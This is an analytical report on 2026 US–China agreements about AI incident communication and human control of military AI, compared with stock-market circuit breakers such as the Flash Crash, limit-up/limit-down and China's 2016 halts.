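Sullivan had admitted in Lima that Donald Trump's incoming team had not assured him it would carry the agreement forward. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced the most definite commitments on AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held preparatory talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Lonergan recounts that the Americans proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was greater transparency between the two leading AI powers.

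The governments announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both provide for a dialogue about risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

The two statements also use different names for the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless if both governments treat the terms as synonyms, but it could cause trouble if one later argued that the channel covered only very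 advanced systems, since many dangerous military failures could involve ordinary software.

A larger gap concerns the channel's purpose. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details decide whether the channel can slow anything down, because a warning about a dangerous AI system helps only if someone on the other side is available and authorised to receive it, and can reach the people who might otherwise respond as if to an attack.

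CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work could be more useful in a confrontation than the AI channel, because military officers will often see an aircraft or ship behaving strangely before anyone knows that software is the cause.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

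Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders' agreement on military AI was one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three descriptions of the agreement.

Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

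These are different rules. If a patrol boat's software decided by itself to fire on a small drone, it would break a rule requiring a human in any military decision that AI makes, but a rule limited to major actions would probably allow it. If a general approved a large offensive and AI then selected and attacked every target without further approval, the offensive would satisfy a rule about launching operations, because a human was involved in the launch, but it might well violate a ban on autonomy in major military actions.

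Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A nuclear launch is clearly major, so any of his versions of the agreement would cover what Lima covered. Beyond that, the agreement's scope is unclear. An officer who commands a unit, an operator who approves each shot and an engineer who sets the software's limits are all involved in some sense.

China's account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions, autonomy or major actions, and it attributes the remark to Xi without saying that both leaders agreed to it. Xi's words could cover Bessent's agreement, but could equally refer to keeping civilian AI systems from escaping their developers' control. The Chinese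 readout in September had used nearly the same phrase about human control.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nine days after the meeting, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now, the evidence for the agreement is an American official's description in a television interview. By contrast, both governments published the Lima statement, though it was only one sentence long.

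It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reports that when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the first meeting would be, its spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions plans for an action plan on the wider relationship but no session on AI. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the dialogue, or officials may have met without announcing it.

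### What a free promise is worth

Sceptics can use the stag hunt to argue that B learns nothing from A's promise of restraint. Even if A secretly intends to automate, it gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 when B keeps a person in the decision, so it has a reason to make the promise whether or not it means to keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about promises in games of this kind. It is especially strong for a pledge that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check.

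The objection is weaker for the decision that the Lima statement covers. Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without asking them. If A gains no more from automating the final order alone than from automating it alongside B, A has no motive to mislead B. Automating the order might also be worse for A than waiting for a human decision, whatever B does, because an error in A's own software could then destroy it. In that case neither government needs the other's promise, and the pledge is believable because keeping it requires so little of either side.

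In early warning and battlefield weapons, by contrast, speed can bring a real advantage. A's promise to keep people in those decisions would therefore be worth more to B, but B should also trust it less. The move from Lima's narrow sentence to Bessent's "major military actions" is a bigger step than it may appear, because it extends a promise that both sides probably wanted to keep into an area where each has reasons to break it.

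Lonergan's case for the 2026 arrangements does not depend on believing such promises. She judges the arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development on either side. By that standard, a notice that a naval drone has malfunctioned could be valuable even if the sender would never accept an inspection of its code.

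Sullivan defended the Lima statement on similar grounds. He said that negotiators had to "start somewhere" with basic principles and build from there, and that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything about it. A shared sentence can help because officials on each side are freer to discuss a subject their superiors have already endorsed, and anyone inside either government who opposes an automated launch system can cite it.

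Events over the following two years support a modest version of this argument. The principle survived a change of American president, which Sullivan could not promise, and the two governments later agreed to a dialogue and a channel for incidents. But the 2026 agreements may have resulted more from the rapid progress of AI than from anything said in Lima, and their published terms include no rule for warning, assessment or release. The next rules need not be ambitious to be useful. The governments could agree that neither will let a single automated system both detect an attack and confirm it, or that a human must approve a launch at the time and not only in advance. Either rule would be hard to verify, but the officers who design these systems would at least know what their leaders had promised.

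## The Flash Crash and the trading halts American exchanges share

American exchanges compete for the same orders, but since 1988 they have agreed to halt trading at the same time when share prices fall far enough in a single day. Their agreement sets an exact threshold, and anyone watching the market can see when prices reach it, whereas the US–China statements don't define human control. The first versions of the rule did not prevent the kind of crash that fast automated trading later made possible.

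### Planned halts after 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. The next day the markets nearly shut down. Trading stopped in many shares because sellers far outnumbered buyers, and several options and futures exchanges closed temporarily without coordinating. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, recalls rumours that some clearing houses, which guarantee trades, were in financial trouble.

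A task force under the banker Nicholas Brady argued that exchanges should plan their halts in advance instead of waiting for "chaos and system failure" to impose them. In October 1988 the exchanges adopted a *market-wide circuit breaker*, a halt to trading on all of a country's exchanges triggered by a large fall in a share index. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 percent, would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points, about 19 percent, would stop it for two.

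The triggers were fixed in points, so they shrank as a percentage of the Dow as the market rose. By July 1996, 250 points was only 4.5 percent of the Dow and 400 points was 7 percent. Regulators urged the exchanges to raise the triggers, and in early 1997 the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points. As percentages of the Dow, these were still far below the original levels.

Trading first stopped under the rule on 27 October 1997. The Dow came within seven points of the first trigger at 1:59 p.m., recovered about 70 points, then fell again and reached the trigger at 2:36. Trading resumed half an hour later, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes. That set off a second halt at 3:30, which was supposed to last an hour but ended the day's trading because the market closed at 4:00.

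The President's Working Group concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. Firms had enough cash, their systems were keeping up, and most traders waited for the market to reopen. Half of the S&P 500 shares traded in New York were trading again within two minutes of the halt's end, compared with six minutes after the opening bell on a similar day the week before. Fear of an early close may have made traders sell faster before the second halt. This "magnet effect" became a bigger issue in China in 2016.

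In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds for halting trading with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent. They also decided that a 10 percent fall would not stop trading after 2:30 p.m., so that the market could close normally.

### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began two minutes after that cut-off. Prices had already been falling because of worries about Greek government debt. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the joint investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

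The investigation focused on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Buyers and sellers agree on a price for the index at a later date, so the contract's price reflects what traders expect shares to be worth. It trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which CME Group owns.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's algorithm starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
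| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini |
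| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling while prices are rising |

The mutual fund company had set its algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with more cautious algorithms, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

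The volume rule created a feedback loop. Suppose, for illustration, that traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth, and volume rises to 30,000. The algorithm now sells 2,700 a minute, though no new investor wants to own them. The summary calls this back-and-forth trading a "hot-potato" effect. By 2:45:28, the orders waiting to buy the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

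None of the programs had to malfunction for this to happen. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the three previous trading days and did not cause the crash. This is compatible with the regulators' account, in which the large sale started the crash and ordinary high-frequency trading made it worse. Reviewing each algorithm separately might not have revealed the danger.

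### What five seconds could do

A safeguard in the Chicago exchange's own system triggered the pause, which applied only to futures. During those five seconds, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, "ultimately leading to the market rally". The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also treated the pause as evidence that a halt can help.

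The timing supports them. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45. It sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, yet prices rose. Since the algorithm was still selling, the recovery must have come from buyers returning, and the pause gave them a moment to do so. But this is a single case, and the low price might have attracted the same buyers a few seconds later without a pause.

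A pause this short leaves very little time for human judgement. It could give programs time to update their prices, and perhaps a trader time to cancel an order, but no committee could discuss what was wrong. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if a major news event moved the market.

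### Firms and an exchange that slowed down alone

While futures were recovering, a second crisis began in individual shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell at all times had each programmed their own systems to halt when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and the firm's losses before restarting.

These safeguards made sense for each firm, but when many firms withdrew at once, almost nobody was left to fill the orders that kept arriving. Some were filled at *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that market makers left in place only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. Investors sold shares for a penny each or bought them for $100,000 each. Over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades were at least 60 percent away from it. The exchanges cancelled those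 trades after the market closed.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also slowed trading on its own. When a share's price moved quickly on its market, the exchange switched that share from automatic trading to a manual auction, a change it called a "liquidity replenishment point". Joe Ratterman, the head of the rival exchange operator BATS, attacked this practice the day after the crash. Ratterman (2010), in *BATS Exchange CEO*, said that a break of perhaps 30 to 60 seconds might have calmed the market when most trading in a share took place on the New York floor. By 2010 the floor handled only 20 to 25 percent of trading in the exchange's own listed shares. Other traders ignored the exchange's prices during these auctions and sent their orders elsewhere.

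This could make a fall worse. Suppose an investor's broker has an order to sell 1,000 shares at the best price available. Buyers in New York will take all 1,000 at $40. On the other exchanges, buyers will take 500 at $39.50 and 200 at $38, and after that only a stub quote of one cent remains. If New York is open, the investor gets $40,000. If New York is in slow mode and the broker goes elsewhere, the investor gets $27,353, of which the last 300 shares bring in only $3.

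Ratterman had a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, and the regulators' preliminary report did not settle whether the slow mode had made matters worse. Euromoney read the report as suggesting that it had, but InvestmentNews' *Biggest loser in May 6 plunge?* pointed out that the report contained no finding that the slow mode had widened price swings. Larry Leibowitz, the New York exchange's chief operating officer, nevertheless acknowledged that the auctions could push orders towards exchanges with few buyers. The summary of the final report mentions New York's pauses only as an early sign of stress and focuses mostly on the firms that withdrew.

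The New York exchange slowed trading and kept people involved, but its rivals did not do the same. It lost orders to them and failed to slow the market as a whole. Much of the harm fell on investors whose orders went elsewhere. An exchange that expects this has a reason to give up its slow mode, even if it believes every exchange should have one.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that every exchange would stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. The SEC also banned stub quotes, and in 2012 it approved two broader rules that still apply, one for the whole market and one for individual shares.

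### The rule for the whole market

The Dow had fallen about 9 percent at its lowest point in the Flash Crash, just short of the 10 percent trigger. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because it would have come after the 2:30 p.m. cut-off. The 2012 version replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and lowered the triggers to 7, 13 and 20 percent. It also shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes and allowed them until 3:25 p.m. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) explains how the 2012 version works.

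Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 6,000.

| Fall from yesterday's close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent (Level 1) | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent (Level 2) | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent (Level 3) | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A central data processor calculates the three levels before the market opens, and from 9:30 a.m. it receives a new value of the index every second. If the index falls to 5,580 at 11:00, the processor sends a message that the market has reached Level 1. Each exchange then sends a halt message for every share listed on it, and the options exchanges stop too. At 11:15 the listing exchanges start to reopen their shares through auctions, which collect orders and match them at a single price.

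If the index then recovers to 5,700 and falls back to 5,580, trading continues, because each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. A further fall to 5,220 would trigger a second 15-minute halt.

The rule does not stop slower declines because it measures each day's fall from the previous day's close. *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell well over 5 percent in five sessions in November 2026. Five daily falls of 4 percent would cut the index by more than 18 percent without causing a single halt. The rule addresses a loss of buyers on one day and was never meant to keep share prices from falling.

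Other countries use similar rules. On 29 July 2026 South Korea's exchange stopped share trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8 percent during a sell-off in technology shares, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

### The rule for a single share

*Limit-up/limit-down* keeps each share's trades within a moving price band and pauses trading in the share if its price stays at the edge. It takes effect far more often than the market-wide rule. For large companies, the band extends 5 percent either side of a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the exchanges' own committee for the rule, gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25, which can trade between $23.75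 and $26.25.

The following sequence applies those figures to a falling share:

1. At 11:04:00 the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell reaches $23.75. The highest price that anyone will pay is $23.50, which is outside the band, so no trade can happen at that price.
2. The share enters a *limit state* for 15 seconds. Anyone can still buy at $23.75.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and trading continues.
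4. If the offer is still there at 11:04:15, every exchange pauses the share for five minutes.
5. The listing exchange then reopens the share through an auction, and new bands apply.

The bands also follow the market. If the average price falls to $24, the new band runs from $22.80 to $25.20. The processor ignores changes of less than 1 percent, so an average of $24.80 would leave the old band in place. Because the bands move, a share can lose a fifth of its value over an afternoon without a pause if it falls gradually. The bands immediately block any trade in which a program tries to sell the share at one cent.

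Most other shares above $3 have bands of 10 percent, and cheaper shares have wider bands. The exchanges double the band for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

In 2025 the LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Only 11 percent of limit states led to a pause. In the rest, someone traded or withdrew an order within 15 seconds. Pauses rose 22 percent from 2024, and about 65 percent of them were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no need to change the bands. The figures don't show how many limit states would have passed harmlessly without the rule, since some of these shares might have sold at a slightly lower price.

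### When hundreds of shares paused at once

The rule's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, after a fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. The S&P 500 fell less than 6 percent, so the market-wide rule did not halt trading.

Traders normally work out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. They could not do this reliably that morning because many of those shares were slow to open or had paused. Some funds fell much further than the shares inside them, paused, reopened at a poor price and paused again. Halting a share removed information that traders needed to price the funds holding it, and the rule could not account for that link.

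The exchanges have since made the previous day's close the first reference price for any share that opens without a trade. Several exchanges also limited the price at which a reopening auction could finish. If the price falls outside the limits, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the limits, to give buyers more time to arrive.

There is some evidence on the second change from March 2020, when two exchanges used these extendable auctions after market-wide halts and Nasdaq did not. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that trading in funds with an extendable auction was less likely to pause again within five or thirty minutes. The two groups of funds may have differed in other ways. Nasdaq has since adopted the same method.

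### Four halts in March 2020

As COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days within a fortnight. These were the first market-wide halts since 1997.

| Date | Halt began | Auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
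| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening bell. On those mornings, the E-mini had already fallen 5 percent overnight, the most the Chicago exchange allowed, so its price could no longer show how much further traders expected shares to fall. The rest of the fall came all at once when the share markets opened. On 16 March the index crossed the 7 percent threshold after one second, before most of its shares had completed an opening auction.

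The exchanges fixed this mismatch in October 2020. The Chicago exchange changed its overnight limit to 7 percent, the same as the first trigger for shares, and added a limit of 3.5 percent on rapid moves. Futures now also resume trading five minutes before a market-wide halt in shares ends, so that investors have a fresh price before the auctions.

Another, less visible weakness was that the Chicago exchange did not receive the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand, which took about a minute each time. Across the four days, traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts after the official start of the halts, and those trades stood. The options exchanges received the automatic message but still had to cancel about 5,000 late trades.

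The Working Group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". More than 9,000 shares and funds had stopped promptly, and every S&P 500 share had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group recommended making the rule permanent without changing its triggers.

The exchanges wrote this assessment of their own rule together with FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers. Their advisers came from large investors and trading firms: BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. This group understood the systems better than almost anyone. Their account of how the halts operated is detailed and includes the faults, but their finding that the halts calmed the market calls for more caution.

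The group compared the four days with January 2020, a quiet month, and with other turbulent days that spring. It had no equally severe falls in which trading continued to compare them with. Prices usually move most just after the opening bell and then settle down, so some of the calm after the three morning halts would probably have come anyway. The group also overstates one result when it concludes that price swings settled at levels similar to January's. In its detailed analysis, it reports this mainly for funds and says that swings in general settled near the level of the other turbulent days.

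A fairer test would compare days when the index fell barely 7 percent with days when it fell slightly less. March 2020 had only one near miss, on 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 percent and then stopped falling. By the group's 2021 count, the index had fallen 7 percent during a day only 16 times since 1962, so good comparisons will remain scarce. The evidence is strong that exchanges can all stop together and reopen without a breakdown, but much weaker on whether prices behaved better than they would have without a halt.

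### Why no exchange keeps trading

An exchange that ignored a halt could collect fees while its competitors were closed, but under the rule it would gain very little. Exchanges report trades to shared data feeds, so others would see a forbidden trade almost immediately, in far less time than the halt lasts. Other exchanges could refuse to recognise the trade, or the regulator could act against the exchange that allowed it. An exchange also needs brokers willing to trade on it, and they answer to regulators too.

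The rules bind all trading venues at the same time, so an exchange that wants to slow down no longer has to fear what happened to the New York Stock Exchange in 2010. Every venue must maintain procedures that prevent trades outside the price bands. Each exchange that takes part in limit-up/limit-down must agree to any substantial amendment, and the SEC must approve it.

Exchanges also have little room to dispute whether a halt should begin, because the processor applies a published percentage to a public index and sends everybody the same message. No exchange has to decide whether its rivals are telling the truth about the danger, and none can delay the halt by asking for more evidence. People mostly use their judgement earlier, when the exchanges choose the threshold, and later, when traders decide what to do during the pause.

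Regular tests reveal misunderstandings before a real halt. The data processors simulate market-wide halts four times a year, and each exchange must take part at least twice. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20 percent fall. They adopted a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. The Working Group also wanted the most important trading firms to take part in at least one test every year.

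These advantages depend on a regulator that all the rivals already obey. The SEC can order an American exchange to change its rules, but no comparable body can give orders to the American and Chinese armed forces. Even in the American markets, cooperation was weakest between the share markets, which the SEC regulates, and the futures markets, which the CFTC regulates. The mismatched limits and the halt by conference call both arose from that division.

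### Trading through the night

Exchanges plan to trade overnight, when the shared rules do not currently apply. Limit-up/limit-down applies from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and the processor starts monitoring the index for a market-wide halt at 9:30. The SEC (2026) noted in January that some private trading venues already handle shares overnight, and by then it had approved plans from several exchanges to do the same. Sung's *Expanding Market Access* (2026) described a plan by the exchange operator Cboe to trade nearly 24 hours a day, five days a week, from December 2026. The SEC scheduled a public discussion for 17 September on preparations for the longer hours, according to freewritings.law's *SEC Announces Roundtable on Preparations for 24 Hour Trading* (2026).

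In May 2026 the exchanges jointly proposed temporary protections for trading from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. The LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) sets a fixed price band for each share, based on its official closing price and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20 percent below the lower of the two prices to 20 percent above the higher one. If a share closed at $50 and last traded at $46, it could trade overnight between $36.80 and $60. The exchanges copied the 20 percent figure from the private venues and plan to replace the fixed bands with moving ones once they have collected enough data.

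The overnight version has no automatic pauses, according to *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The listing exchange may halt trading in a stock, but a person must decide to do so, and trading then stays halted for the rest of the session. This gives people more control, but they may hesitate, and fewer of them are at work overnight. The exchanges reasoned that fixed price bands would be simple to introduce and that a thin market most needs protection from mistaken trades.

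The exchanges expected both overnight trading and the new bands to start on 6 December 2026, but they noted in their proposal that the trading could begin without the bands. Each exchange would then depend on whatever safeguards it had adopted itself, much as exchanges did before the common pause of 2010.

The plan could also bring back the kind of mismatch the exchanges fixed in 2020. If the futures limits adopted that year still apply, the E-mini cannot fall more than 7 percent overnight, while a fund that tracks the same index could fall 20 percent. If bad news came at 2:00 a.m., the futures would hit their limit first. Anyone who still wanted to sell could turn to the fund, which would have far fewer buyers than during the day.

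## China's 2016 circuit breaker and the evidence that halts can speed up a fall

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. The rule closed the stock markets early on two of those days, and many traders thought it had made the falls in share prices worse. They suspected that investors who saw a halt coming had sold early, while they still could, which brought the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

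### Four days in January

The CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent of its value between June and August 2015. China's securities regulator hoped a circuit breaker would prevent another panic. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, describe how it worked. If the index moved 5 percent in either direction from the previous day's close, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading ended for the day.

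The first trading day of 2016 was Monday, 4 January. Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* reported that shares opened lower after figures showed manufacturing shrinking for a fifth month. Investors also expected a ban on share sales by major shareholders to end that week.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index is down 5 percent and trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
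| Trading resumes | About 1:27 p.m. | About 9:57 a.m. |
| Index is down 7 percent and the market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On the Monday, trading surged after the halt and peaked in the last minute before the market closed. According to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), regulators defended the rule but said it needed fine-tuning and investors needed time to adapt. On the Thursday, the market was open for only 14 minutes in total, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, calculated that by then share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December.

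The narrow gap between the two triggers made the first halt dangerous. If the index had closed at 100 the day before, trading stopped at 95, and a further fall of just 2.1 percent, to 93, closed the market for the day. Under the American rule, trading first stops at 93, stops again after a further fall of 6.5 percent, to 87, and ends for the day only at 80.

A Chinese investor who still wanted to sell after the first halt therefore had good reason to hurry, and the 15-minute pause had given everyone time to realise this. By Thursday 7 January, investors had also seen what happened on Monday 4 January, which may be why the market closed only one minute after the first halt ended on Thursday, compared with about six minutes on Monday.

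The timing doesn't prove that the rule caused the falls. Something else had already pushed the index down 5 percent on both days, and the selling might have continued without the rule. Jian and colleagues say no major economic news came out while the rule was in force, but this is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing figures that unsettled investors on the Monday.

### Why traders might sell early

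*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gave the standard explanation of the magnet effect. In its model, traders who need to sell would normally spread their sales over time, because selling everything at once pushes the price down. If a halt might prevent the later sales, they sell sooner.

Suppose yesterday's price was 100, the price is now 96.5, and a halt rule closes the market for the day if the price falls to 95. A group of funds needs to sell 2,000 shares today. Every 1,000 shares they sell in an hour lower the price by one point, and new buyers bring it back up by the next hour. Without the rule, the funds sell 1,000 shares now and 1,000 in an hour, and the price never falls below 95.5. With the rule, they worry that the market will close before they can sell, so they try to sell everything now. The price reaches 95 after 1,500 shares and the market closes,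 leaving the funds with 500 shares they could have sold if nobody had rushed.

Each fund may still be acting sensibly. Suppose a fund that waits gains half a point per share if the market stays open but loses three if it closes. If *q* is the probability of closure, waiting is better only when 0.5(1 − *q*) is greater than 3*q*, so the fund should sell now if it puts the chance of closure above one in seven. As in the stag hunt, each fund that sells early gives the others more reason to do the same.

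The length of the halt makes a large difference. If trading would stop for only 15 minutes, and getting stuck would cost the fund a quarter of a point, it should wait unless the chance of a halt is above two-thirds. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

Subrahmanyam's traders have to sell for reasons outside the model. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in a draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a similar effect among investors who choose how many shares to hold. Optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy extra shares. They can take this risk while the market is open, because they can sell if the price falls. They can't sell once the market closes, so they have to pay off their loans before it does. The price must then fall far enough for the pessimists to put all their own wealth into shares.

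In the draft's main example, optimists start with 90 percent of the wealth. Suppose they think a share is worth 100 and pessimists think it is worth 98. While the market is open, the price is about 99.8 because the optimists have most of the money. If the market is about to close for the day, the price falls to 98, even though nobody has learned anything new about the companies.

Ordinary bad news therefore moves prices more as a closure approaches. In a simulation, the daily volatility of the share price, a measure of how much it typically moves, peaks at about 3.2 percent without a halt rule. Under a rule with a 5 percent trigger, volatility reaches 6 percent at the trigger if a quarter of the trading day has passed, but only 4.5 percent if three-quarters has passed, because investors would be stuck for less time.

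One benefit of the simulated rule is that it makes extreme price swings within a day less common. Its effect on prices can also reverse if the optimists are rich enough to hold all the shares without borrowing. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, because it prevents useful trades but also protects irrational investors from some of their own mistakes.

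### Laboratory markets

Because researchers can't rerun a real crash without its circuit breaker, they can instead compare different rules in small experimental markets. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, ran nine markets with eight traders each. Nearly all the traders were master's students, who earned about $30 on average. They traded certificates that paid random dividends, in three-minute periods. When a price moved more than 5 percent, an experimenter drew a card to decide whether to stop trading.

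| Rule | Markets | Trades per minute while open |
|---|---|---|
| Market closes for the rest of the period | 3 | 2.6 |
| Market stops for 30 seconds | 3 | 1.9 |
| No halts | 3 | 1.8 |

The threat of closure made people trade almost 40 percent faster, while the threat of a short halt made almost no difference. In a questionnaire afterwards, one trader who had faced possible closure wrote that the "possibility of interruption made me aggressive". No one in the markets with short halts reported trading sooner, and one person said a halt "gave me more time to think".

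This fits the calculation for the funds, in which rushing is worthwhile only if the loss from getting stuck is large enough. But prices strayed no further from the certificates' expected value under either halt rule than with no halts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that traders hurry to avoid a closure, but not that their hurry distorts prices. With three markets for each rule, it could easily have missed a modest effect on prices.

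### Tests on the Chinese data

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in minute-by-minute prices of Chinese index futures. For the CSI 300 contract, they had 624 minutes of trading under the rule and 2,700 from the ten trading days before it. As the index fell towards the 5 percent trigger, the futures price was no more likely to fall in the next minute and its ordinary volatility did not rise significantly, so two of the expected signs of the effect were missing.

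Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the trigger. For each percentage point closer, the chance of a jump in the next minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance was only 1.6 percent. Near the trigger, more traders wanted to buy or sell immediately, but the number of standing offers did not increase to match.

They also examined an earlier period with no circuit breaker, when the index moved enough that the rule would have halted trading. Closeness to the 5 percent level had no significant effect on jumps in that period. This is the best evidence that the threshold itself mattered, not just the size of the fall. But the result for the CSI 300 contract depends on only ten jumps. The effect was similar for futures on a second index but not significant for those on a third.

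The study also excludes all trading after the first halt on each day, because including it could have biased the results. It therefore doesn't cover the final minutes of trading on 4 and 7 January, which damaged the rule's reputation most. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied both days and concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

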